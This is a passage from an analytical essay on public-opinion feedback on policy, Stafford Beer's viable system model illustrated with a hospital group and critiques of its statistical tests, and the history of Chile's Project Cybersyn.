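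The model worked very well for defence, though it was tested on only fifteen observations. Each 1 per cent increase in approved spending, after inflation, reduced net support for more spending by 2.7 points, and the model accounted for 84 per cent of the variation from year to year. The response to spending on social programmes was much weaker. People responded to spending on welfare, but not reliably to spending on cities, education, health or the environment taken separately. A 1 per cent increase in total spending on all five reduced net support by only 0.18 points.

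Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025) help explain the difference in *What moves (spending) mood?*, which analyses American opinion on four social programmes from 1973 to 2019. People responded to total social spending and to the president's party, wanting less spending under Democrats and more under Republicans, but they did not generally respond to spending on individual programmes. The public's signal therefore has very little variety. It may show Congress that voters want more social spending without showing whether they are short of schools or hospitals.

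The public's signal regulates policy only if the government acts on it. Wlezien and Soroka (2012), in *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link*, tested in 17 countries whether the public responds to policy and whether policy responds to the public. They found support for the model, though the results varied with political institutions. They expected federal systems to weaken the public's response, because voters find it hard to tell which level of government has done what. McGann, Dellepiane‐Avellaneda and Bartle (2022), in *Dynamics of public opinion and policy response under proportional and plurality elections*, object that such comparisons have at most four observations of opinion per country over twenty years, too few to show how policy adjusts over time.

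McGann and colleagues studied two countries in more detail. In the Netherlands, where parties govern in coalitions, public spending followed opinion, with the largest effect after three years. In the United Kingdom, spending overshot. Voters who thought the opposition incompetent kept re-electing a government after they had stopped wanting its policies, so spending could move away from what they wanted for years. A new government then overcorrected. A comparison of two countries cannot establish that the voting system caused the difference, but it does show that replacing a government is a slow and crude way to correct an error.

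On immigration, the loop seems to work in only one direction. *Immigration as a thermostat?* covers 13 West European countries from 1980 to 2017. Countries admitted fewer asylum seekers after opinion turned against immigration, but opinion did not respond significantly to the number admitted. Even if the estimated effect is real, ten more asylum seekers per thousand residents would shift opinion by only about 1 per cent, and the average inflow was 1.2 per thousand. Some caution is warranted, because the number of asylum seekers reflects wars abroad as well as government policy.

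The model also does not fit every issue. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021) think it suits issues on which political parties disagree, but not nonpartisan issues or those on which society's values are changing. For example, as Americans came to accept same-sex marriage, legalising it did not make them want less of it, because the policy they preferred (P*) was moving too fast for changes in actual policy (P) to matter much.

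### Automatic responses and new decisions

Some parts of the budget do respond smoothly, without a vote in parliament. When unemployment rises, more people claim benefits and tax revenues grow more slowly. Taylor counts these automatic stabilisers as a kind of policy rule. They resemble a proportional regulator because the extra spending depends on how many people have lost their jobs. They soften the fall in household incomes but do not bring the jobs back.

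Central banks and automatic stabilisers best fit the description of a regulator because someone decided in advance what to watch and broadly how to respond. They can correct only a limited range of disturbances. A central bank can usually deal with a change in demand that moves inflation by a few points, as long as interest rates are not already near zero, but it cannot quickly correct a large supply shock without unacceptable economic harm. Elected governments as a whole regulate much more loosely. They tend to follow public opinion on large and visible matters such as total spending, sometimes years late. When they have no agreed measure or routine for a subject, as with the first laws on AI, they must work out what to watch as well as what to do.

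Governments can still make new political decisions quickly when an emergency is obvious. In March 2020, American unemployment insurance did not cover most self-employed people, and its ordinary payments were too low for a shutdown of much of the economy. Within weeks, Congress extended it to many of those workers and added $600 a week to every recipient's benefit. This was an extreme jump compared with most budget changes, but the disturbance was also extreme, and a formula written for ordinary recessions would have left millions without an income.

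## Stafford Beer's viable system model and the attempts to test it

An organisation can regulate one thing well and still fail. A hospital might keep its waiting times down while its buildings decay and its best surgeons leave. Beer's viable system model is meant to cover everything an organisation must do to be "viable", by which he meant able to keep a separate existence. It consists of five functions, numbered Systems 1 to 5, and the channels that connect them. Beer claimed that an organisation is viable if and only if it has all five working together. Consultants have used the model for decades, but researchers began to test it statistically only in the 2000s.

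### The five functions in a hospital group

The five systems in Beer's model are functions. In a group that runs four hospitals in neighbouring towns under a single board, for example, one person may perform several of these functions, and a single function may occupy hundreds of people.

System 1 consists of the units that do what the organisation exists to do. Here they are the four hospitals, each with its own managers. A hospital receives patients from its town, and money, staff and agreed goals from the group. It sends treated patients home and reports its results to headquarters. System 1 is weak if a hospital cannot act on what it sees, for instance because it needs permission to hire a temporary doctor. Beer thought that takeovers often caused this weakness. Buyers promise to respect a new subsidiary's autonomy, and may mean it, but he called the promise "poppycock" because a unit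 always loses some freedom of action when it joins a larger group. He also warned that a subsidiary with too much freedom might take over its buyer.

System 2 is coordination. Suppose one hospital fills up in the morning and diverts its ambulances to the next town. By evening the second hospital is full and diverts them back. Each hospital acts sensibly, but both swing between full and half-empty. A shared count of free beds and an agreed rule for transfers would reduce these swings. System 2 receives each hospital's plans and reports on its beds and staff, and sends out timetables, common standards and warnings of clashes. Without it, the hospitals compete for the same nurses and ambulances.

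System 3 manages the whole group in the present. The finance director and the chief operating officer might do most of this work. They receive the hospitals' results and requests, and send back budgets and goals. *A Test of the Viable System Model* (Schwaninger and Scheef, 2016) describes this exchange as a negotiation in which the units account for their results in return for resources. System 3 also looks for gains that no single hospital would pursue, such as moving all heart surgery to one site. It should overrule a hospital only when the group's cohesion is at risk, because too much interference weakens System 1. If System 3 is weak, however, each hospital might buy a scanner that stands idle half the week.

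Most of System 3's information comes from reports that the hospitals write themselves. System 3* (pronounced "three star") checks those reports directly on the wards. For example, an auditor compares patient records with the reported waiting times, or a manager walks around and talks to the porters. These checks are occasional, and their findings go to System 3. Without them, a group would see only the reported figures, even if they were false, as the British government did when some hospital trusts altered their waiting lists.

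System 4 deals with the outside world and the future. In a hospital group, this work might fall to a strategy team, some medical researchers and whoever follows government policy. They receive news about the ageing population, new drugs and the number of nurses in training, and they need System 3's account of what the group can do now. They send out forecasts and proposals. A group with a weak System 4 may run smoothly but be unprepared when a new drug removes the need for one of its surgical wards.

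System 5 decides what the organisation is. For example, the board might have to choose between remaining a general service for four towns and becoming a cancer centre. System 5 receives proposals and unresolved disputes from Systems 3 and 4, and sets policies that limit what everyone else may do. If it is weak, the group may gradually become a different organisation without anyone having chosen that.

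### Present against future

Suppose the group has £20 million to spend. System 3 wants more nurses this winter, and System 4 wants a day-surgery centre that will open in six years. Beer's second axiom of management is that the variety of System 3 equals the variety of System 4. In practice, each side needs enough people, information and options to answer the other. If System 3 has a large finance department with monthly figures and System 4 has one part-time planner, the money will go to nurses every year, whatever the merits of the centre.

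According to a journal Beer quotes, when Systems 3 and 4 lose touch, System 3 develops tunnel vision and System 4 becomes prone to "flights of imagination". Beer's remedy was an operations room in which Systems 3, 4 and 5 could work together, and he had one built in Chile.

Beer's third axiom is that System 5 deals with whatever Systems 3 and 4 cannot settle. If they resolve 18 of their 20 disputes, the board, as System 5, has to resolve only two. A small board can therefore manage a large group, but only if Systems 3 and 4 are evenly matched.

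Boards often fail at this because their members usually rose through System 3. Beer calls them uneasy "demi-gods with no clear duties beyond being wise and pleasant". When a hospital gets into trouble, they go back to the kind of problem they understand and stay there. If System 4 is also missing, nobody is left to plan or exercise judgement. Beer compares such an organisation to a cat that has lost its higher brain, which kicks when prodded but does nothing else.

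### Alarms that nobody can hold back

Bad news from a hospital ward usually reaches the board through several managers, any of whom may delay or soften it. Beer's algedonic signal, named from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, can move up without their having to pass it on. Each unit continually compares what it achieves with what it could achieve using its existing resources. If an operating theatre performs 80 operations a week and could perform 100, the ratio is 0.8. A statistically unusual change in the ratio alerts the local manager. If the manager does not fix the problem within an agreed time, the alert moves up a level, and it can eventually reach the board. Unusually good results also trigger a signal, so that others can copy what worked.

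The hard part is deciding what counts as unusual. Suppose a ward averages two infections a month, and infections occur independently. Chance alone would then produce seven or more in a month about once in 18 years. If seven infections triggered an alert, a group with 200 such wards would get about one false alarm a month, and with a trigger of five it would get about ten. The delay before an alert moves up is therefore essential, because it lets ward managers deal with most alarms before they reach the board. An alarm also carries very little information, so somebody still has to find out what went wrong.

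### Systems within systems

Beer's principle of recursion is that every viable system contains viable systems and is contained in one. Each of the four hospitals has its own operations, coordination, management, outlook and identity. Each hospital's orthopaedic department has them too, and a surgeon who follows the research on artificial hips may be its System 4.

*Principles for embedding learning and adaptation into New Zealand health system functioning* explains that the model's structure is the same for a whole health system, a hospital, a department and a single clinical service, so staff at every level can describe their problems in the same words.

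The group is also an operation within a larger system. Slides from Metaphorum (2022), a network of people who work with Beer's model, place primary, secondary and community care inside regions, and the regions inside NHS England. Support services such as payroll do not count as viable systems in this scheme, because they do not produce what the organisation exists to provide.

Recursion reduces the work at each level. If four hospitals each regulate their ten departments well, the board can deal with four hospitals instead of forty departments. Recursion also lets an analyst place the same organisation in different diagrams, since a teaching hospital belongs to both a university and a health service. Beer accepted that every viable system belongs to an infinite number of chains of nested systems.

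Taken literally, the principle has no stopping point. Departments contain people, people contain cells, and Beer continued the series down to molecules. But a molecule cannot anticipate the future, so the principle works better as advice on designing organisations than as a theorem about all viable systems.

### From the nervous system to first principles

Beer's first formal version, published in 1960, used set theory to map a brain onto a company that made steel rods. People found it hard to follow, so in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) he replaced the mathematics with the language of the nervous system. Systems 1 to 3 corresponded to the parts that run the body without conscious thought, and Systems 4 and 5 to higher parts of the brain. Some readers objected that this was only an analogy. A brain's coordination of its muscles does not by itself show that a hospital group needs a System 2.

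*The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) therefore derived the model again, starting from Ashby's law. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each operation faces an environment with more variety than its managers can match, so they must attenuate that variety and amplify their own.
2. Operations in the same organisation can disturb one another. Beer's first axiom is that the variety they generate equals the variety absorbed by six vertical channels: the shared environment, direct links between operations, System 2, System 3, System 3* and the algedonic signals.
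3. The environment changes, so the organisation needs a System 4 to match System 3.
4. Something must settle what Systems 3 and 4 leave unresolved, and this is System 5.

By then, Beer believed that having all five functions was both necessary and sufficient for an organisation to be viable. Schwaninger and Scheef call this a very bold claim, since theories of organisation generally offer only necessary conditions.

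The derivation gives good reasons for each function, but it is not a proof like Ashby's. Ashby's law sets a minimum for the regulator's variety and allows any surplus, whereas Beer's axioms require the varieties of different parts of the system to be equal. The axioms are also assumptions, and applying them strictly would require a common unit for measuring the variety of a finance department and a planning team. Ashby's law also does not by itself require a System 4, because his table lists the disturbances in advance.

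Beer conceded that the choice of five subsystems was arbitrary and that dividing the functions another way might have produced a different number. But he thought that, however the functions were divided, something must close the system and give it an identity.

He also limited the claim of sufficiency to organisations in a suitable environment. When a person dies in a box without air, nobody concludes that the theory of the human body is wrong. Similarly, a well-organised hospital group might collapse if the government stopped paying for treatment. This limit is reasonable, but unless someone specifies beforehand which environments are suitable, a defender of the theory can blame the environment for any collapse.

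### Whether any organisation could fail to fit

People often asked Beer whether any organisation that exists is viable by definition. He answered that it may not exist for long, as happened with the makers of buggy whips, and that it may be surviving inefficiently or at enormous cost. His answer treats viability as a matter of degree and as a prediction about the future, which makes the model easier to test.

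It is much harder to show that a function is missing. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which applies Beer's model to artificial intelligence, follows the usual reading that each function must be present in some form, "however informally or imperfectly". On that reading, a café owner can be a complete viable system. She is System 1 when she serves coffee, System 2 when she draws up the rota, System 3 when she counts the takings, System 4 when she reads about the office block going up next door, and System 5 when she refuses to sell alcohol. If she never reads the news, an analyst could still count her private worries about the future as System 4.

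Beer reports that Richard Foss mapped the model on to a cell, an annual plant and a honeybee colony, and Beer thought such results showed the model's generality. They may equally show that matches are easy to find, which was the point of Ashby's joke about the Rock of Gibraltar. Experts also disagree on what to match. Schwaninger and Scheef use "System 1" for the management of the basic units, while others also include the work itself.

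According to *Value, Variety and Viability* (2011), Beer wrote in 1985 that analysing an organisation with the model establishes conventions, which are more or less useful but neither true nor false. That seems to conflict with his offer to let evidence falsify the model. The two positions are compatible if only the labels are conventions, such as calling the strategy team "System 4". Once an analyst has chosen the labels and written down what would count as not having a System 4, researchers can test whether organisations without one fail more often.

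### Reports from people who use the model

Most of the evidence for the model comes from consultants and researchers applying it to single organisations, several of them hospitals. *Systemic Problem Structuring in a Complex Hospital Environment using Viable System Diagnosis* (Vik, Finnestrand and Flood, 2021) describes work with the orthopaedic department of a large Norwegian hospital, where patients faced unacceptable waits. Doctors, managers, technologists and administrators took part in the diagnosis, which produced an agenda for debate. *Utilising VSM insights to address health system disconnects* (Paine and Foote, 2024) uses interviews and workshops to study how governance, management and operations had become disconnected in a specialist clinical service, and proposes three new types of organisational fault. *Hospital management from a systemic perspective, using VSM* (SCiO, 2023) describes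 a merger of municipal hospitals and assigns functions such as risk management and quality control to the model's five systems.

In these cases the model helped people organise a discussion, which is valuable where each profession sees only its own part of the problem. But to show that the diagnosis was right, the Norwegian researchers would have needed to predict which change would shorten the waits and then measure whether it did.

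The Covid-19 slides from Metaphorum show another limit. According to the slides, the main obstacles to a better response at an English hospital trust were exhausted and scarce staff, old buildings, an authoritarian culture and changing national guidelines. The trust's chief medical officer praised the analysis as a valuable toolkit for future pandemics. But old buildings are not a missing function, so the trust would have had them even if all five systems had been in perfect order.

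Larger claims are supported by less detail. A guide from Metaphorum (2022) credits Beer with showing efficiency gains of 30 to 60 per cent, but Beer did not claim that his consulting had brought about massive change. He said that an experienced user of the model could find about half a dozen causes of concern within a day or so, including some that people had deliberately hidden. That is impressive if the concerns were the important ones, but a consultant looking for faults in any large organisation would probably find that many. *Five experiences with the viable system model* (Pfiffner, 2010) draws on more than 100 consulting and training projects and reports that most managers learn the model quickly.

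Schwaninger and Scheef write that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported an unsuccessful application of the viable system model, and that many people who wrote case reports wanted to persuade others of its usefulness. Even if nine in ten applications succeeded, a hundred applications would include about ten failures. The lack of reported failures therefore suggests selective reporting, and the number of published successes is weak evidence of how often the model works.

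### The first statistical tests

Two dissertations at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland attempted better tests. Benjamin Frost studied communities of practice at Siemens, groups of employees who share knowledge about a common kind of work. He had already written with Schoen about how to sustain such groups in *Viable Communities within Organizational Contexts* (2004). According to Schwaninger and Scheef's summary, his dissertation, *Lebensfähigkeit von Communities of practice im organisationalen Kontext* (2005), found a strong correlation between how well developed a community's functions were and how long it lasted.

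Frost measured the right kind of outcome, whether a community continued to exist. But such a community does not have to cover its costs, and it can end simply because its members change jobs, so the result may not carry over to companies that can go bankrupt.

Cristina Crisan Tran surveyed start-ups in 2006 and obtained 104 completed questionnaires. Schwaninger and Scheef report that her results were ambiguous, though System 4 had a significant positive influence on viability. Her respondents also had great difficulty telling Systems 3, 4 and 5 apart. In a young firm, the founder may do all three jobs. This fits Beer's view that the systems are functions, but it makes a questionnaire about them unreliable.

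### The Austrian survey

Schwaninger and Scheef wanted a larger sample, so they surveyed people at a business congress in Klagenfurt, Austria, with a questionnaire they had shortened by about a third after a trial with 53 respondents. They collected 349 questionnaires, mostly from senior managers and owners, and judged 261 usable. Forty questions covered the five functions. For System 3, for example, they asked whether headquarters allocates resources to the basic units and regularly checks whether the units meet their goals.

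To measure viability, they asked the same managers to rate their firm's culture on eleven scales, such as open to closed, adaptive to unadaptive and modest to arrogant. They argued from earlier research that the favourable qualities help organisations last. The table gives the association between each function and the culture rating, after controlling for the other functions and the firm's age and size.

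| Function | All 261 firms | 181 firms with 50 or more people | 80 smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.154 | 0.136 | 0.165 |
| System 2 | 0.206 | 0.249 | 0.190 |
| System 3 | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.190 |
| System 4 | 0.131 | 0.163 | 0.092 |
| System 5 | 0.238 | 0.183 | 0.304 |

In the full sample, Systems 1, 2, 4 and 5 had significant positive associations with culture, but System 3 did not. In small firms, System 3's association was significantly negative and System 4's was not significant.

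The result for System 3 does not mean that firms would do better without central management. On its own, System 3 had a positive correlation of 0.4 with a better culture. The relationship turns negative only after allowing for the other functions, which overlap with it a good deal. Schwaninger and Scheef's explanation of the result is more troubling. They had set out to refute the model, as the stricter kind of test. When one of their predictions failed, they first ruled out faulty questions, because they had derived the questions carefully from the theory. They then suggested that the questions had missed newer forms of management, such as virtual teams. They may be right, but a study does little to test a theory if a failed prediction leads only to a new questionnaire.

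The respondents' answers also gave no statistical grounds for separating System 3* from System 3, so the researchers merged the two. They reported that the other functions were distinct, but the five-part model scored 0.80 on a common index of fit, below the usual minimum of 0.90.

Balance among the functions had no significant effect. Schwaninger and Scheef measured it by how much a firm's five scores differed. This is a loose test of Beer's idea, which concerns the balance between Systems 3 and 4. A firm with matching scores for those two would still rate as less balanced if its System 1 score were very different.

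### What the culture ratings measured

The survey's greatest weakness is its measure of viability. Each manager both described the firm's structure and rated its culture, a limitation that Schwaninger and Scheef acknowledge. A manager who is happy at work may rate everything favourably. If structure and culture were unrelated, but the respondent's mood accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in each rating, the two ratings would still have a correlation of 0.56. The survey found the same correlation between the total score for the functions and the score for culture. Mood is unlikely to matter that much, but it could produce a large part of the association.

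Some of the questions about Beer's systems also overlap with those about culture. One System 5 question is whether the firm treats long-term issues separately from short-term ones, and the culture scales include long-term versus short-term orientation. Similarly, shared values count towards System 2 and coherence towards culture. Part of the association may therefore come from asking nearly the same thing twice.

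The firms' age is the one direct sign of survival in the data. The firms were 53 years old on average, and age had almost no correlation with the total score for the functions (0.03) or with culture. If well-developed functions keep firms alive, one might expect older firms to score higher on them. The lack of correlation is weak evidence against the model, since a firm's structure today may differ from the structure it had in earlier decades, but age is closer to Beer's definition of viability than modesty or openness is.

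Schwaninger and Scheef also tried three financial measures, including growth and the share of equity in the firm's capital. The results were inconclusive, which they attributed mainly to the measures' focus on the past. They expected firms that are successful now but immoral or irresponsible to suffer for it sooner or later. They gave no date, so a firm's continued success could not count against that expectation.

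Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It reports that 4 organisations had four strongly developed functions, 15 had three, 34 had two, 88 had one and 212 had none. These total 353, more than the 261 questionnaires analysed and even the 349 collected. Two of the later analyses give a total of 273 firms, although in one of them the large and small firms add up to 261. These discrepancies probably do not change the main associations, but they make it unclear which firms each result describes.

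If the count of 212 is even roughly right, it is awkward for Beer's model, because most of these organisations had no strongly developed function yet were still operating and able to send managers to a congress. A defender could reply that the functions were weak but still present. The count may also have a different explanation, because the paper does not state which end of its scales counted as high. The printed culture question puts the favourable word on the left, so numbering the boxes from left to right would give the healthiest firms the lowest scores. If the questions about structure ran the same way, the 212 organisations would be those with no weak function, and the positive associations would remain because both scales would be reversed.

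Finally, the survey drew its participants from a congress, so no failed firm could take part. It therefore cannot show what distinguishes surviving firms from those that failed.

*Governance for intelligent organizations* (2018) concludes from case studies and a large survey that "high confidence in the model is justified". This conclusion is much stronger than a sample of surviving organisations can support.

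### Organisations in crisis

Pfiffner's (2017) dissertation at Utrecht University, *System viability of organizations and the aetiology of organizational crisis*, used an outcome much closer to viability, namely whether an organisation was in a slowly developing crisis that threatened its existence. It excluded sudden catastrophes. Pfiffner turned Beer's conditions into a questionnaire, used it to assess 135 institutions, and found that those that met the conditions less well were much more likely to be in crisis.

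SysCoI's *System viability of organizations and the aetiology of organizational crisis* (2018) quotes the consultant Patrick Hoverstadt, who gives the correlation as −0.78 across 137 organisations. Hoverstadt misreads this as predicting crises with "almost 80% accuracy". A correlation of −0.78 means that differences in one measure account for about 61 per cent of the variation in the other (0.78² ≈ 0.61). It is not the share of organisations that the model would classify correctly. Even so, it is a very strong association for research on organisations.

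The direction of cause is less certain. Pfiffner used structural equation modelling, which estimates the strength of a causal link assuming the researcher is right about what causes what. A crisis can also damage the functions. A company that is running out of money may close its research department, cancel its audits and have its board take over daily operations. An assessor who arrived then would find Systems 3*, 4 and 5 in poor condition, although all three might have worked well before the crisis. SCiO's *Predicting Organizational Crisis using the VSM* (2018) presents the findings as a way to predict crises, but predicting one requires assessing the organisation while it is still healthy.

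### A test that the model could fail

Suppose researchers assessed several hundred organisations now and returned in ten years. Beer's claim would make these predictions:

| Assessment now | Still independent in ten years | Failed within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All five functions present | As predicted | Evidence against sufficiency |
| At least one function missing | Evidence against necessity | As predicted |

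On a strict reading, a single organisation in either of the cells marked as evidence against the claim would refute it. Assessment errors alone would put some organisations in those cells, so it is fairer to ask how much a missing function raises the rate of failure.

The sample would have to be large enough to include failures. If 2 per cent of organisations fail each year, a sample of 500 would produce about 90 failures in ten years. The researchers would need written rules for deciding that a function is missing, so that nobody could credit a firm with an informal System 4 just because it survived. Two assessors should apply the rules separately, using documents and visits as well as managers' opinions, and their level of agreement would show whether the functions are recognisable. The researchers would also have to decide beforehand how to classify a profitable firm that sells itself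 to a rival, since it stops existing separately without having failed in the usual sense.

Well-run firms probably have good coordination, good planning and plenty of cash, so the model should also predict failure better than debt, size and age do. Testing its more specific predictions would help. Firms without a System 2 should suffer mainly from conflicts between their units, and firms without a System 4 mainly from outside changes they did not foresee. If lacking any one function led equally to every kind of trouble, the five systems would measure little more than general competence.

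Beer proposed a small team of "organizational pathologists" who would rush to dying organisations, try to save them and, if that failed, carry out a post-mortem before the people involved rewrote the history. This is a good idea, but the team would also have to examine living organisations. A finding that 60 per cent of dead firms had lacked a System 4, for example, would not suggest that the lack of one contributed to their failure if 60 per cent of living firms lacked one too.

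Company records could supply some of the data. GWS's *Protokoll SynergyLab 11* (2026) reports a talk by Carola Ritzinger-Roll about a medium-sized machine builder that uses Beer's model and how to measure the firm's viability from long-term company data. Data from one firm cannot test the model, but similar records from many firms, including some that later closed, would let researchers assess each firm's structure as it was before anyone knew the outcome.

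An experiment would test a single function more quickly. A health service could randomly choose which of its hospital groups receive a shared bed count or a programme of unannounced audits, much as the researchers in Punjab chose which purchasing officers received more authority. It could compare waiting times and reporting errors after a year or two. A positive result would not prove that the function is necessary for survival, but a hospital board could use it to judge whether adding the function is worth the money.

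## Project Cybersyn in Chile, 1971 to 1973

Beer had one chance to try his ideas on a whole state sector. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old Chilean engineer, asked Beer to help manage the companies that the country's new socialist government was nationalising. Flores held the third-highest post at CORFO, the state development corporation in charge of those companies. By the end of the year, the state had taken over the largest mining companies and 68 other firms. Some takeovers were unplanned, because workers had seized their own factories. The government put managers called interventors in charge of these firms. It divided the posts equally among the coalition's parties, regardless of how many competent people each had, and some workers refused to listen to an interventor from a rival party.

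Beer arrived in November 1971 and designed Project Cybersyn with a small team that Flores had chosen. It was meant to show CORFO quickly how production was going in every state firm, and to settle who should deal with each problem. President Salvador Allende approved the plan but insisted that the system be decentralised, free of bureaucracy and open to workers' participation. Allende said "at last, the people" when Beer, explaining his model, reached System 5, which he had reserved for the president.

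The historian Eden Medina interviewed the participants and read their letters for *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006), which appeared in Spanish as *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (Medina, 2014). She gives a longer account in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2011). Raúl Espejo, who directed the project in Chile, gives his own view in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (Espejo, 2022).

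### What the team built

The project had four parts, which were at very different stages when the armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973:

| Part | Purpose | State at the coup |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | A telex network linking state firms, CORFO and a central computer | In regular use |
| Cyberstride | Software that picked out unusual factory figures | Running for some firms, but not in regular use by the government |
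| CHECO | A simulator for trying out economic policies | Experimental |
| Operations room | A place for officials to study the results and decide what to do | A prototype that never went into operation |

Cybernet relied on old technology because Chile had few computers and the team could use only one. It ran on telex machines, which send and print typed messages over telephone lines or radio links. The national telecommunications company had 400 of them in storage that the previous government had bought but never installed. Medina explains in *Project Cybersyn* that this was a lucky find because the United States had cut off much of Chile's credit and the country was short of foreign currency for imports. The team sometimes won over factory managers by offering a free telex machine, and some owners of private factories asked to join to get one. Beer's early reports described control in real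 time, but each firm sent its figures only once a day. Espejo recalls that data and reports arrived a few days late, which the team called "almost real time".

To prepare a factory for Cyberstride, engineers drew a flowchart of its production and chose about five critical measures, such as raw material use. They also tracked the share of workers absent, as a sign of "social unease". A British team at the consulting firm Arthur Andersen wrote a temporary version of the software, which produced its first printout on 21 March 1972. The software used Bayesian forecasting, a method that revises the probabilities of several explanations as new figures come in. If a mill's output fell from 100 tonnes a day to 90, for example, the program estimated whether this was a passing anomaly, a lasting drop or the start of a decline. It discarded normal figures, so it was an attenuator in Beer's sense.

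The engineers also had to decide how Beer's model applied to each firm. According to Espejo, they argued over whether quality control belonged to System 1, 3 or 4, and whether a finance department counted as an autonomous unit. Beer's *Brain of the Firm* did not cover these questions, so the engineers had to ask him or work out the answers themselves.

A team in England did most of the work on CHECO, using simulation software that Jay Forrester had developed at MIT. When they tested the simulator on national statistics, the results were disappointing. Beer's team blamed the age of the statistics, though a faulty model of the economy could have produced the same results.

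The operations room had seven chairs in a circle, surrounded by screens. Users pressed large buttons instead of typing, because Beer assumed that the men using the room would not know how to type. The team finished a prototype with very limited functions in late December 1972. Critics have since complained that the room displayed plenty of information but gave people few ways to send out their decisions. Espejo concedes that this may be partly fair and blames the rush of the last few months. On 8 September 1973 Allende asked the team to move the room to the presidential palace, but the coup came three days later.

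The team planned to have 30 firms connected by August 1972. In May 1973 Allende told Congress that the system covered 26.7 per cent of nationalised industries, or more than a hundred, which together earned half of the sector's revenue. This figure included firms that had joined only to some degree, and a much lower estimate is that engineers had modelled and connected about twenty factories. The two figures may measure different things, since a firm that had a telex machine and no flowchart could exchange messages with CORFO, but Cyberstride could not check its production.

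### The path of a warning

Suppose output at a state textile mill falls because its looms keep breaking. Under Beer's design, the warning would travel like this:

1. The mill sends its daily figures by telex to the national computer centre, where Cyberstride finds that output is outside its normal range.
2. The centre alerts the mill's interventor, who has a fixed time to solve the problem, say three days.
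3. If output has not recovered by then, the alert goes to CORFO's textile committee.
4. If the committee cannot solve the problem either, it goes to CORFO's general management, who can meet senior officials in the operations room to move resources or test a new plan on the simulator.
5. If they fail too, the head of CORFO decides how to intervene.

The original plan went no higher than CORFO. In December 1972 Beer drew a larger one that extended to the Ministry of Economy.

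The time limit in step 2 determined how much freedom the mill had. Engineers set a limit for each factory, and Beer called setting these limits "designing freedom". A long limit would give the interventor more independence, but a shortage of cloth might meanwhile spread to the clothing factories that the mill supplied. A short limit would bring in officials even when the mill could have coped alone.

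Late data would have made the time limit harder to set. If figures took three days to arrive, the interventor would get the alert on day 3 and might repair the looms on day 4. When the time ran out on day 6, the latest figures would be from day 3, so the alert would go to the committee even though the mill had already solved the problem.

In practice, the staff do not seem to have followed the rule. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office processed the figures each day and sent the results to CORFO without notifying the interventors. Telexes in the project's archive suggest instead that the computer centre alerted the firm, CORFO's telex room and Espejo at the same time. On either account, the firm had no time to solve the problem before CORFO knew.

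### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 an association of 40,000 truck owners stopped work to prevent the creation of a rival state body. Shopkeepers, bank employees and professional associations joined them, and the strike soon threatened the government's survival.

Flores proposed a command centre in the presidential palace for about 35 people, including the president, the cabinet, party leaders and trade unionists. He also set up separate centres for transport, industry, energy, banking, agriculture, health and the supply of goods. Telex machines connected the centres, and the Cybersyn team had already installed many of these machines. A secret telephone network with 84 numbers linked the most important people.

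The industrial centre was Cybersyn's telex room at CORFO, where about twenty machines ran at once. Beer estimated that the whole network carried 2,000 messages a day. Some reported which roads were open and where trucks were available. Espejo remembered that an interventor who was running out of fuel could ask the committee for his industry, which would pass the request to firms that could help. Gustavo Silva, who was responsible for energy at CORFO, said the network let the government coordinate 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of a strike by 40,000 truckers. With so few trucks, the government had to avoid sending any down a blocked road or to a factory that already had fuel, and the telexes helped it send them where they would do the most good.

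The government survived, though Allende had to bring three senior military officers into his cabinet. The telex network clearly helped, but it is hard to tell how much. Most of the evidence comes from the people who ran it, and nobody has estimated how much food and fuel would have reached its destination without it. Workers also contributed a great deal by defending factories against attacks, adapting machines to new tasks and delivering essential goods directly to the public.

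A second truck strike, in August 1973, showed the limits of good communication. The government again used the network to find trucks and open roads, but could not stop its opponents from attacking the trucks, buses and trains that were still running. By the middle of the month, twenty people had died.

### Telex machines or cybernetics

Nothing in Medina's history suggests that the simulator or the statistical software helped to defeat the October strike, and the operations room was unfinished. Flores later said "Forget technology" of his command centres and described the network as one of "normal people". Medina considers this too simple, because the officials needed the telex machines to exchange news so quickly. But she reports that in the months after the strike, people did not associate the telex network with Cybersyn, let alone with Beer's theories.

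Beer's design still deserves some credit. Cybersyn's main contribution was to put many of the telex machines in place before the emergency. Without the project, they might have stayed in storage. Letting firms and industry committees exchange requests directly also resembles the coordination that Beer assigned to System 2, but an experienced logistics officer who had never heard of cybernetics could have thought of the same arrangement. Most of the success in October was probably due to ordinary telex machines and good organisers.

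After the strike, CORFO used the network to compile a daily report for the presidential palace on production, transport and shortages. The data were a few days old, whereas Chile's economic statistics had previously taken about six months to arrive. The network thus greatly reduced what Deutsch called lag, or at least the part spent waiting for information.

Flores and Beer drew opposite conclusions from the strike. Flores became minister of economics and lost faith that technology could solve problems such as runaway inflation, hoarding and the threat of violence. Beer expanded his plans to cover distribution and consumption as well as production. He had already proposed installing meters in a sample of homes so that people could signal how much they liked televised political speeches.

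In Medina's history, the telex network was the part of Cybersyn that mattered most to the government, but Espejo thinks the project's "huge contribution" was the viable system model, not its technology. He notes that the large companies that later hired his consultancy to install a new version of Cyberstride turned out to be more interested in understanding their own organisations. This is evidence that managers elsewhere found the model useful, but not that it improved the management of Chilean factories. Tomás Kohn, one of the project's engineers, wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not seen a single manager really motivated by the project's central idea, and that only a few of the team understood the concepts. He said managers accepted the new tools as a way to make traditional management more efficient.

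### The charge of central control

The public learned about Cybersyn in January 1973, and many commentators assumed it was a tool of state control. The Chilean magazine *Ercilla* ran an article about "Mr Beer's Big Brother", and the right-wing *Qué Pasa* told readers that the government was controlling them by computer. In Britain, *New Scientist* and *Science for People* also criticised the system as too centralised. It became harder for Beer to defend the system when the military government of Brazil and the apartheid government of South Africa invited him to build similar ones.

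Beer replied that the critics had misunderstood the word "control", by which he meant a system's ability to regulate itself. A factory would run its own affairs and have the first chance to solve its problems. Higher managers would hear of a problem only if it lasted long enough to threaten others. He called the choice between centralisation and decentralisation a myth, because no organisation could survive at either extreme. If a failing factory could never alert anyone above it, the whole economy might suffer.

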